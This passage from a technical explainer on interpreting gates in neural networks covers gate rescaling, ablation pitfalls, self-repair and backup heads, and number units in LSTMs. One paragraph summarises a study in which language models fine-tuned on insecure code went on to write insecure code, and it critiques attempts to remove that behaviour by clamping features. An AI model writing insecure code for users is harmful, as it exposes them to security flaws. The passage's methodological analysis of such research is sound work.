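| Network A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | $0.9x_1 + 2x_2$ |
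| Network B | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 2.22 | $0.9x_1 + 2x_2$ |

The two networks compute the same function, and in both of them the second input has more than twice the effect of the first. But the second input has the smaller gate in network A and the larger one in network B. The prediction loss is the same for both, so minimizing it does not favor either network.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) make this argument about image networks in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*. They multiply each channel (the output of one learned filter) by a learned factor and delete the channels with small factors. They point out that the factors would be meaningless if training could shrink a factor and enlarge the filter's weights to compensate. So they use the factors in batch normalisation, which standardises each channel before multiplying it. The weights before the factor then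 can't compensate for it, but the weights after it still can, even if there is a ReLU in between, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output.

Bounding the gates doesn't solve the problem either. In both networks above, the gates lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and act on standardised inputs.

A penalty on the size of both the gates and the weights fixes the scale. If training adds a small multiple of $g^2 + w^2$ to the loss, the penalty for a given product $a$ is smallest when both factors equal $\sqrt{a}$. The gates in the example would then be 0.95 and 1.41 (if they may exceed 1), which ranks the inputs correctly. A penalty on the gates alone wouldn't fix the scale, because training could shrink every gate and enlarge the weights after it.

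Some readings of a gate's values remain valid under rescaling even without a penalty. A gate of exactly zero blocks its input whatever the next weight is, though a sigmoid gate never reaches zero. If a gate varies with the input, rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two of its values, because $c$ cancels. A gate that is 0.9 on one example and 0.3 on another passes three times as large a share of its feature on the first. Comparing one gate across examples is therefore safer than comparing the gates of different features.

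Even with the scale fixed, a small gate doesn't prove that its feature has little influence. If the gates depend on the inputs, a feature can affect the output through another feature's gate. Suppose the output is $g_2(x_1)\,x_2$ and the gate on $x_1$ itself is closed. If $x_2 = 4$ and a change in $x_1$ raises $g_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the output rises from 0.4 to 3.6.

### Seven features of simulated EEG

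Deshmukh and colleagues compared gate values with the results of retraining. They simulated EEG with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for interacting groups of neurons. They trained a network to infer four of the model's parameters, such as connectivity strength, from the seven summary statistics mentioned earlier. Each statistic was computed at each of five electrodes, and the subnetwork that sets the gates received all seven as input, averaged over the electrodes. Some networks had independent sigmoid gates, and others had softmax gates, whose values add up to one.

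For the benchmark, they retrained the network without each feature in turn, on nine seeds, and measured the fall in $R^2$. $R^2$ is 1 if the inferred parameters are exactly right and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the mean. A feature's gate score is its gate value times the absolute value of the standardised feature, averaged over simulations that the network hadn't trained on.

| Feature | Fall in $R^2$ without it | Sigmoid score (rank) | Softmax score (rank) |
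|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Retraining without total signal power lowered performance five times as much as retraining without any other feature, yet this feature had the lowest sigmoid score and the second-lowest softmax score. The rank correlation between gate scores and retraining results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. The correlation between the two kinds of gate scores was 0.64.

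The disagreement doesn't depend on one feature. Without total signal power, the correlation was still −0.41 for both kinds of gate. The gated networks didn't perform badly either. Their $R^2$ was 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates, compared with 0.791 with no gates.

However, part of the disagreement comes from how the score is calculated. The average absolute value of a standardised feature depends on the shape of its distribution, and is lower for a feature with a few extreme values. When Deshmukh and colleagues used the gate values alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21 but remained significantly below zero.

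The softmax scores in particular show little about the gates. Seven equal gates would be about 0.143 each, and the average absolute value of a standardised feature can't be much above 1, so equal gates could have produced every softmax score in the table. The agreement between the two kinds of gate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores depend on the same feature magnitudes and would tend to agree even if the gates were unrelated.

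### Is retraining the right benchmark?

Deshmukh and colleagues call retraining the gold standard and "a causal measure by construction". It is causal, but as the earlier example of two correlated features showed, a network retrained without a feature performs almost as well if other features can replace it, even when the original network relies heavily on the removed feature.

That could well be happening here, because dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope all describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, so each can partly replace the others. Total signal power has no such substitute. On the usual definitions, doubling the whole signal changes its power but none of the other six features. So the trained network may rely on dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility, as their high gate scores suggest, even though a new network trained without them performs only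 slightly worse.

Redundancy can't explain why total signal power scored low. Networks trained without this feature did much worse, and the sigmoid-gated network matched the full ungated one, so the gated network almost certainly used the information in total power.

Total power might have a low gate score because the weights after its gate are large, or because it affects the output through the other six gates. The subnetwork that sets those gates also takes total power as an input.

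A test on the trained gated network would separate these explanations. The researcher would set one feature at a time to its average and measure the fall in $R^2$. Standardised features have an average of zero, so for the main network this is the same as closing the gate. The researcher should make the replacement separately in the main network's input and in the gating subnetwork's input.

- If replacing dominant frequency in the main network causes a large fall, the network relies on that feature, and retraining gave it a low score because other features can replace it. If the fall is small, its high gate score is misleading about this network too.
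- If replacing total power in the main network causes a large fall, later weights are making up for its small gate. If the large fall comes from replacing it in the gating subnetwork, it acts through the other gates.

Deshmukh and colleagues didn't run a test of this kind. Their 90 training runs were only enough to cover three designs with all features and the seven exclusions under one of those designs. They therefore compared at least one kind of gate with retraining results from networks of a different design. Testing the gated network itself would avoid that mismatch.

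### Attention weights as explanations

NLP researchers had already argued over the same inference for attention weights. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on LSTMs with attention.

Attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, their average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients (how strongly a small change to each word would affect the output) and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Changing the weights also often made little difference to the output. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight, but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random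 typically moved that prediction by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlations but objected to the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, so the model wouldn't produce the weights that an experimenter sets by hand for each review. The average film review also has 179 words, which leaves a lot of freedom to find different weights that give the same result. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be valid.

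As a control, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models with different seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes, it varied a great deal. The attention weights of their adversarial LSTMs, described earlier, differed from the originals less than the weights Jain and Wallace had set by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that, because such models exist, anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights should be cautious.

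Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Changing the weights in a fixed network is a post-hoc test of what a prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace's results still hold for that question, since many predictions hardly depended on how attention was distributed. Their results are compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's reuse experiment, which showed that the weights also tend to mark informative words. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), researchers have since argued that the answer depends heavily on the language task.

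When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65, probably because an LSTM's states mix information from different words. The EEG gates act directly on the input features, so such mixing can't explain their low correlations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran a control in which they fixed all attention weights to be equal and trained the rest of the network. On one set of news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They concluded that such data can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions, since attention that a model doesn't need is unlikely to explain anything. By that standard, the sigmoid gates in the EEG study were unlikely to show which inputs mattered, because the ungated network did just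 as well.

Rescaling affects attention too, because a large weight on a small vector may contribute less than a small weight on a large one. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a method by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the weighted vectors.

### Gates built to select features

Gate values have correctly shown which inputs matter in some experiments, mostly when researchers designed the gates to close on useless inputs. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) processes tabular data in several steps, each with its own gates on the input features. The gates in a step add up to one, as with softmax, but some can be exactly zero, and a penalty favors gates that concentrate on few features.

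They tested it on synthetic data with known answers. In one dataset, only features 3 to 6 affect the output, and the gates on all the others were almost zero. In another, feature 11 determines whether features 1 and 2 or features 3 to 6 matter. The gates selected feature 11 and were almost zero for all features other than 1 to 6 and 11.

The evidence for this is a set of pictures from models trained on 10 million examples. Arık and Pfister chose that number because it gave sharper gates, but their accuracy results use only 10,000. It isn't clear how well the gates separate the features with less data.

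Telling relevant features from useless ones is also easier than ranking the relevant ones. Arık and Pfister write that a gate's value would correspond to importance if the step after it were linear, but networks A and B above are linear and have opposite gate rankings. On census data, where the true ranking is unknown, TabNet's ranking of 12 features has a 0.64 correlation with the ranking from SHAP, a standard method for measuring each feature's contribution to a prediction. SHAP ranks marital status second, while TabNet ranks it ninth. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a later survey that found little agreement between learned gates and a version of SHAP on the same data.

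Freezing the rest of the network is another way to stop the weights from compensating. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, put one gate on each input of a finished network, start every gate at 1, and train only the gates, with a penalty on their size. A simple case shows why this can work. If a linear network fits its target exactly, with independent standardised inputs, and $a$ is the coefficient of one input, then that input's gate minimises

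$$a^2(g-1)^2 + \lambda g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2a^2}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the coefficients 0.9 and 2 from the earlier example give gates of 0.69 and 0.94, in the right order. Without the penalty, both gates would stay at 1.

When 2 of 50 inputs were relevant, the refitted gates and the gates trained jointly with the network found both inputs every time. When 30 of 100 were relevant, 90.6% of the refitted gates' top 30 inputs were relevant, compared with 100% for jointly trained gates and 96 to 99% for other attribution methods. So preventing compensation doesn't guarantee a better selection.

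*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) hid a few relevant features among many random ones in synthetic data. The relevant features predict the class only in combination. The paper concludes that selection methods based on neural networks are "still far from being reliable" on such data.

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) adds random noise to each gate during training and penalises the expected number of open gates. The noise discourages the network from shrinking a gate and enlarging the next weight to compensate, because the larger weight also amplifies the noise. On the synthetic datasets, the gates settled at 0 or 1. *GRAFT* (2026), a model for predicting survival times, still uses this kind of gate and treats the gates as a measure of importance across the whole population.

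The theory behind these gates assumes that every relevant feature adds information that the others don't supply. If two features are copies of each other, neither does, and the penalty favours closing the gate on one of them even though it is as informative as the other. Spectral slope may be nearly redundant in the EEG data, since retraining without it made no significant difference. A penalised gate might therefore close on it even if the networks trained with all seven features use it.

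## What can make a post-hoc gate ablation misleading?

The test suggested above for the EEG network, which sets one feature at a time to its average, is a post-hoc ablation. Such tests need only a trained network and a few lines of code, but they are easy to get wrong. Researchers often don't state some of the choices that affect the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three: the replacement value, the measure of performance, and the reference set of inputs. The code may also ablate the wrong thing, and other parts of the network may compensate for what it removes.

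### The replacement value

The first example uses the gate $g(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$ and the signal $v(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$. For each of five replacement values, the table shows the average squared change in the output over the same three inputs as before.

| Replacement | What the gate becomes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 16.9 |
| One | 1 | 4.8 |
| Resampled | $g(X')$, where $X'$ is an input drawn at random | 7.7 |
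| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[g(X')] = 0.5$ | 4.0 |
| Optimal | the constant with the smallest change, 0.72 | 2.6 |

The optimal constant is above the mean because this gate is most open on the input with the largest signal. For squared error, this constant is $\mathbb{E}[g v^2]/\mathbb{E}[v^2]$, the average of the gate weighted by the squared signal.

Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement chosen without regard to the input. Resampling amounts to trying many constants and averaging their losses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In their tests on GPT-2 small, for the median component, the optimal constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling. So resampling isn't neutral, even though it uses only values the component really takes.

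To see what zeroing removes, write $\bar g$ for the gate's mean and split the output in two:

$$g(x)\,v(x) = \bar g\, v(x) + \big(g(x) - \bar g\big)\,v(x)$$

The first term depends on the gate's average level, and the second on how the gate varies with the input. Zeroing the gate removes both terms, while holding it at its mean removes only the second. This is why zeroing the constant gate in the earlier example raised the loss but holding it at its mean didn't.

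Closing a gate also removes the signal it controls. Opening it keeps the signal, but how much this changes the output depends on how open the gate usually is. The return gate in Lin and colleagues' shot detector almost always stays near 0.98, so opening it changes very little. The attention gates of Qiu and colleagues averaged 0.116, so opening them all would make a typical head's output more than eight times as large.

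Zero and mean ablation agree when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated selected units in seven language models and compared how much performance fell on grammar tests. In five of the models, the two methods gave almost the same pattern (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999), and average activations were near zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A sigmoid gate is always positive, so its average is also well away from zero unless the gate is nearly always closed.

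Repeating the test with a second replacement value is an easy check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this for its main experiments because zero has no special meaning in a network.

### States the network never met

Training adjusts a network's later weights only to the internal states that training inputs produce. Ablating a gate can create an off-distribution state, unlike any of these, and the later weights may respond in ways that have little to do with the missing gate.

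Replacing a gate with its mean can cause this problem as easily as replacing it with zero. If a gate is always close to 0 or 1, its mean might be 0.5, a value the later weights were never trained with. Resampling avoids unusual gate values but can pair a normal value with the wrong signal. In the first example, giving the input (0, 3) the gate value of 0.95 from another input raises the output from 0.14 to 2.86. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention often produce unnatural states.

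An unnatural state isn't always harmful, because the direction in which it is unusual may not affect what the later weights compute. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore tests detectors on cases where the harmful interventions are known.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags unusual states by their distance from natural ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

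Here $a$ is the altered state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural states. For a single gate, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a gate has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, closing it gives a distance of 18, and opening it gives a distance of 2.

The library's default threshold is 2, which is reasonable for one number but too low for a long vector. If natural states follow a bell curve in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, their typical distance is about 28. A researcher can set a safer threshold using the distances of natural states that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It also makes sense to measure the state after the gate has multiplied the signal, since a normal gate value can still produce an abnormal product.

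Replacement values can also push different inputs in different directions. Suppose a gate is 0.9 on a true statement and 0.7 on a false one with nearly the same wording. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement $r$ by a dose:

$$\lambda(r) = \frac{2(m - r)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two values (0.8 here) and $\Delta$ is the other statement's value minus this one's. A dose of 1 leaves the gate as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other statement's value. Closing the gate is a dose of −8 for the true statement and +8 for the false one. So closing the gate doesn't just remove the difference between the two statements. It gives both of them a value far beyond the one that normally goes with "false".

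### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers usually ablate with a hook, a short piece of code that reads or overwrites a value while the network runs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for GPT-2 small and found a hook in the wrong place. It was meant to zero one attention head, but it acted after the output projection had mixed all the heads in the layer.

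Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head changes the outputs to 1 and −1. A hook that zeroes the first projection output changes them to 0 and 2, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the correlation was 0.001.

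The same mistake is possible with a gate on each head's output, because the projection comes after the gate. Another easy mistake is trying to close a sigmoid gate by zeroing its input score, which leaves the gate half open because σ(0) = 0.5.

Neither mistake produces an error message, so the hook needs its own test. Huang's code checks that the hook changes only the intended values and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

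### Floors and ceilings

Even a correct ablation can seem harmless if the performance measure cannot fall or misses small changes. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where accuracy can fall, but only if an ablation makes another word more probable than the right one. If the probability of the right word drops from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same.

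The logarithm of that probability falls by 0.41 in this example, so it does reflect the change. Huang therefore used log-probability to measure the effect of each head. In Yang and colleagues' recall task, the accuracies of 0.095 and 0.091 are near the floor, so they may also conceal a difference between networks that had lost their gates and networks that never had them. Log-probability might have shown one.

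### Would removing something else do as much damage?

Removing almost any part of a network tends to do some harm, so the damage from ablating one gate is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the grammar study, ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and ablating the same number of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three-quarters of the apparent effect would have occurred without any selection.

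Sometimes the comparison reverses the result. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become active when training teaches a model to reason. They zeroed these heads, as well as two other groups of heads, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. Scores are percentages.

| Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
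|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Linked to reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Active only before the reasoning training | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Linked to trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the heads linked to trivia did far more damage than zeroing the reasoning heads, and on two of the four tests so did zeroing the heads that were active only before the training. Without these comparisons, the first two rows would suggest that the reasoning heads matter for reasoning. Zeroing the trivia heads brought every score to zero, which suggests that it broke the model's output in general. In the 7-billion-weight version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. The smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem, since each year's AIME benchmark combines two papers of 15 problems.

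Huang's controls are more careful. He chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples, then measured their effects on the other half, because the largest effects in any sample are partly luck. Ablating the five one at a time lowered log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412.

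This shows that the five heads matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for everything else. To check, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, so about two-thirds of the damage also appeared on arithmetic. Compared with the differences for random sets of heads, it had a p-value of 0.078. In a larger test, whose size Huang fixed in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274.

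Arithmetic isn't an ideal comparison because the model can't do it at all. A second task that the model does well would give a clearer answer. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage could come from off-distribution states.

### Self-repair

Self-repair also hides damage. When an ablation removes one component, later components may change their output within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output) and partly compensate for the missing one. Unlike the adaptation during training described earlier, self-repair changes no weights.

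Researchers had already noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer:

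- The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit when every other layer's output stays fixed.
- The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers recompute.

The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt the later layers. For example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. An ablation would then make a layer that directly added 10 to the logit appear to add only about 3.

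McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Suppose a component copies the input $u$, so that $x = u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component.

- If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first, and the output is 0 whether or not the first is present.
- If $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise, the later component takes over. With $u = 5$, the output is 5 before and after the ablation.

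Setting a component's output $x$ to 0 can leave a network's output unchanged either because the component contributed nothing or because a later component took over its role when it was removed. Measuring the later component's contribution before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

The 2023 model was trained without dropout, which rules out the early explanation that dropout causes a network to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, on a million tokens of ordinary text and in models of several sizes and families. The repair was incomplete and varied from case to case. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, with no attention or feed-forward layer after them. The final normalisation can cause this by scaling up what remains when an ablation shrinks the vector.

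### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage self-repair can hide. GPT-2 small has three main heads that help it complete a sentence with the right person's name, and earlier work had found eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

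They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead then fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been making up for part of the loss.

One method for finding backup heads measures the effect of ablating each head with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. However, it had an advantage because researchers had originally identified those backups by removing the same main heads. On other tasks, its agreement with measured repair was much weaker, with an average rank correlation of 0.123.

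Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they changed the components that carry a true-or-false judgement by various doses and measured what later components contributed. Most followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

When the slope $\gamma$ is negative, a component contributes more as the original signal weakens. The ablation weakens the signal but doesn't change how the component responds to it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at other doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

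This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of judgement for most of these results, and their line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Closing the gate in the example above is a dose of −8, far outside that range. Setting a gate to several values between its normal value and its replacement would show more than a single deletion.

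### Two gates, either of which is enough

Suppose a network should output 1, and both of its gates are 1 on the inputs of interest. One design outputs the larger of the two gates (the logical OR described earlier), and another outputs their product (the logical AND). The table gives the squared error.

| Gates closed | Output is $\max(g_1, g_2)$ | Output is $g_1 g_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
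| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the first design, ablating either gate alone has no effect, just as if the gate were connected to nothing. In the second design, ablating either gate alone has an effect of 1, so adding the two effects overstates the total. Closing both gates and subtracting the two separate damages from the combined damage gives 1 in the first design and −1 in the second.

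Testing every pair quickly becomes expensive, since 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and a component with two backups passes every pair test unharmed. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead fit switches to all the heads at once. They freeze a trained language model, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, and train only the gates. Like the switches used in pruning, these gates aren't part of the original model. The loss is

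$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of a penalty, and $\sigma^{-1}$, which they limit to a fixed range, is large for gates near 1. The first term keeps the model good at the task. A positive $\lambda$ gently pushes every gate open and a negative one pushes it closed. They start with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from the result once in each direction.

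| Pushed open | Pushed closed | Their label for the head |
|---|---|---|
| Stays open | Stays open | Facilitating |
| Closes | Closes | Interfering |
| Opens | Closes | Irrelevant |

In the $\max(g_1, g_2)$ network, the push to close gates shuts one of them, and the error then keeps the other open. Which gate stays open depends on small differences at the start. From a single fit, we would label one gate facilitating and the other irrelevant, but another fit might reverse the labels. Repeating the fit can therefore reveal a dependence that one fit or one set of single ablations would miss.

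Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to Llama models of 1 to 8 billion weights, using ten seeds. On a set of grammar tasks, only 1.2% of the heads in the smallest model were facilitating with every seed, but 72.1% were facilitating with at least one. On mathematics the figures were 38.3% and 81.1%. They conclude that several sets of heads are each enough to do the same task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

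The 72.1% should be interpreted with care because each head had ten chances to qualify. On the grammar tasks, about 26% of heads were facilitating in a typical fit. If each fit picked its heads at random, about 95% of heads would qualify at least once and almost none would qualify in all ten fits. If the roles were fixed, the same 26% would qualify every time and no others ever would. The real figures are closer to what random selection would produce, which could mean a lot of redundancy or just unstable fitting. Closing the heads that alternate between fits, first separately and then together, would help distinguish these explanations.

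### When an ablation finds nothing

An ablation with no effect may mean that the network doesn't use the component, but every error described so far can give the same result. The test set may also contain few or no inputs where the gate matters. If the gate matters on one input in a hundred and removing it raises the loss on those inputs by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.01.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) reports a null result that seemed to reverse after further training. He fine-tuned language models on insecure code that carried warnings against using it, and the models went on to write such code themselves. He then identified four internal features that were more active when a model did this. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal state, found with a separate tool, and clamping it to zero is much like closing a gate. When he clamped the four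 features while the model was writing, it still produced insecure code 88% of the time. After he fine-tuned it with the features clamped, the rate was 0%.

Enkhbayar concludes that redundant parts of the network compensated for the clamped features, and that only further training could remove the behaviour. This may be right, but the features may also not have caused the behaviour. Making them two or five times as strong had no significant effect either, which fits this simpler explanation, although a rate near 88% leaves little room for an increase.

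The later success doesn't show that clamping removed the behaviour, because the model was also fine-tuned. Fine-tuning alone might have removed it, and Enkhbayar doesn't report a comparison with the same fine-tuning and no clamping. In another of his experiments, training an ordinary model on secure code lowered its rate of insecure code from 16.7% to 10.0%, so the choice of training data has some effect by itself. A second useful comparison would be fine-tuning with four random features clamped, to show whether these particular features mattered.

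A null result is more convincing when the same test has detected an effect elsewhere. A researcher can ablate a component already known to matter, using the same inputs and measure, and report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### A checklist

- Make the hook write the gate's own value back and confirm that the output doesn't change. Then insert the replacement value and check one output by hand.
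- Report the results for the gate closed, open and held at its mean, and name the inputs behind that mean. If the three disagree, find the optimal constant.
- Compare the state after the gate with natural states from other inputs.
- Use loss or log-probability as well as accuracy, and give the score before the ablation.
- Choose the gates to report on one part of the data and measure them on another.
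- Ablate random gates from the same layers for comparison, and repeat the test on a second task that the network does well.
- Record what later components contribute before and after the ablation. If any of them change, hold them at their original values and repeat it.
- Close gates in groups when single ablations find nothing.
- If training follows the ablation, run the same training without the ablation too.

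## How can a behaviour be traced to a gate that nobody designed?

Training can produce gates that are not part of a network's design. Attention sinks may be a common example, because a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. In Qiu and colleagues' model, adding a designed gate largely removed them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares models that have different designed gates on their heads. The sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 6.4% with a gate computed from the current internal state and 41.3% with a gate that ignores the input, at the same perplexity. The paper concludes that sinks are an implicit gate that depends on the input. That's plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because it shows what can replace a sink rather than what a sink does.

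### Showing that something is a gate

The formula for a designed gate specifies the signal that it multiplies. For an emergent gate, a researcher first has to show that it is a gate at all, which takes three pieces of evidence:

- Its activity depends on some condition.
- Changing its activity, with the input left alone, changes a later response.
- The signal it controls is present whether or not it gets through.

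The third test is the easiest to forget. Suppose two networks receive a number $s$ and a condition $c$, and both output $s$ when $c = 1$ and 0 when $c = 0$. The first has a unit $g = c$ and outputs $g \times s$. The second has a unit $u = c \times s$ and outputs $u$. Both units are 0 when $c = 0$, and setting either unit to 0 makes its network output 0, so both pass the first two tests.

We can now run each network with $c = 0$ and $s = 3$, but copy in the unit's value from a run with $c = 1$ and $s = 5$. The first network outputs 3, because its unit is a gate and lets through the number already there. The second outputs 5, because its unit carries the number itself and so is not a gate.

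### Number agreement in an LSTM

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to trace a behaviour to single units. An LSTM's gates are designed, but the design doesn't determine what each unit stores or when its gates open. The language model in the study had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. In "the boys near the car greet", the model has to keep track of the plural "boys" past the singular "car" to predict "greet" instead of "greets".

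"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" describes an experiment that zeroed each of a network's 1,300 units in turn and measured how often the network still gave the right verb form the higher probability. This rate fell most when unit 776 or unit 988 was zeroed.

| Subject and intervening noun | Intact (%) | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
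| Plural, singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Mixed sentences from a corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. The last row alone would not have revealed the role of unit 988, which Lakretz and colleagues found only because they built sentences that depend on that unit.

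The ablations show that the units matter but don't show when they store the subject's number, so Lakretz and colleagues recorded the units' gates word by word. When a singular subject arrives, unit 988 clears its old content and opens its input gate, which writes the number into memory. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate stays nearly closed, so "cars" can't overwrite the number stored at "boy". The output gate opens just before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plurals. The only exception is that the input gate doesn't fully close on the word right after the subject.

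Zeroing either unit did little harm when the verb closely followed the subject. Ten other units also encode whether a noun is singular or plural, but only for the most recent noun, which is enough in short sentences.

Something also has to set the gates of units 776 and 988 at the right moments. Lakretz and colleagues found units whose activity predicts how many phrases are open at each word. On most tests with an intervening noun, zeroing these units together lowered accuracy more than zeroing random groups of the same size did. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, far more strongly than most other units' weights do.

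If this reading is right, unit 1150 is a gate that nobody designed, since it controls when other units store and release information. The second piece of evidence is the weak point, because the one-by-one ablations included unit 1150, but only ablating units 776 and 988 consistently brought accuracy down to about chance. A more direct test would switch off unit 1150 halfway through "the boys near the car" and check whether "car" then changes the number stored in the number units.

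### Reports of an injected concept

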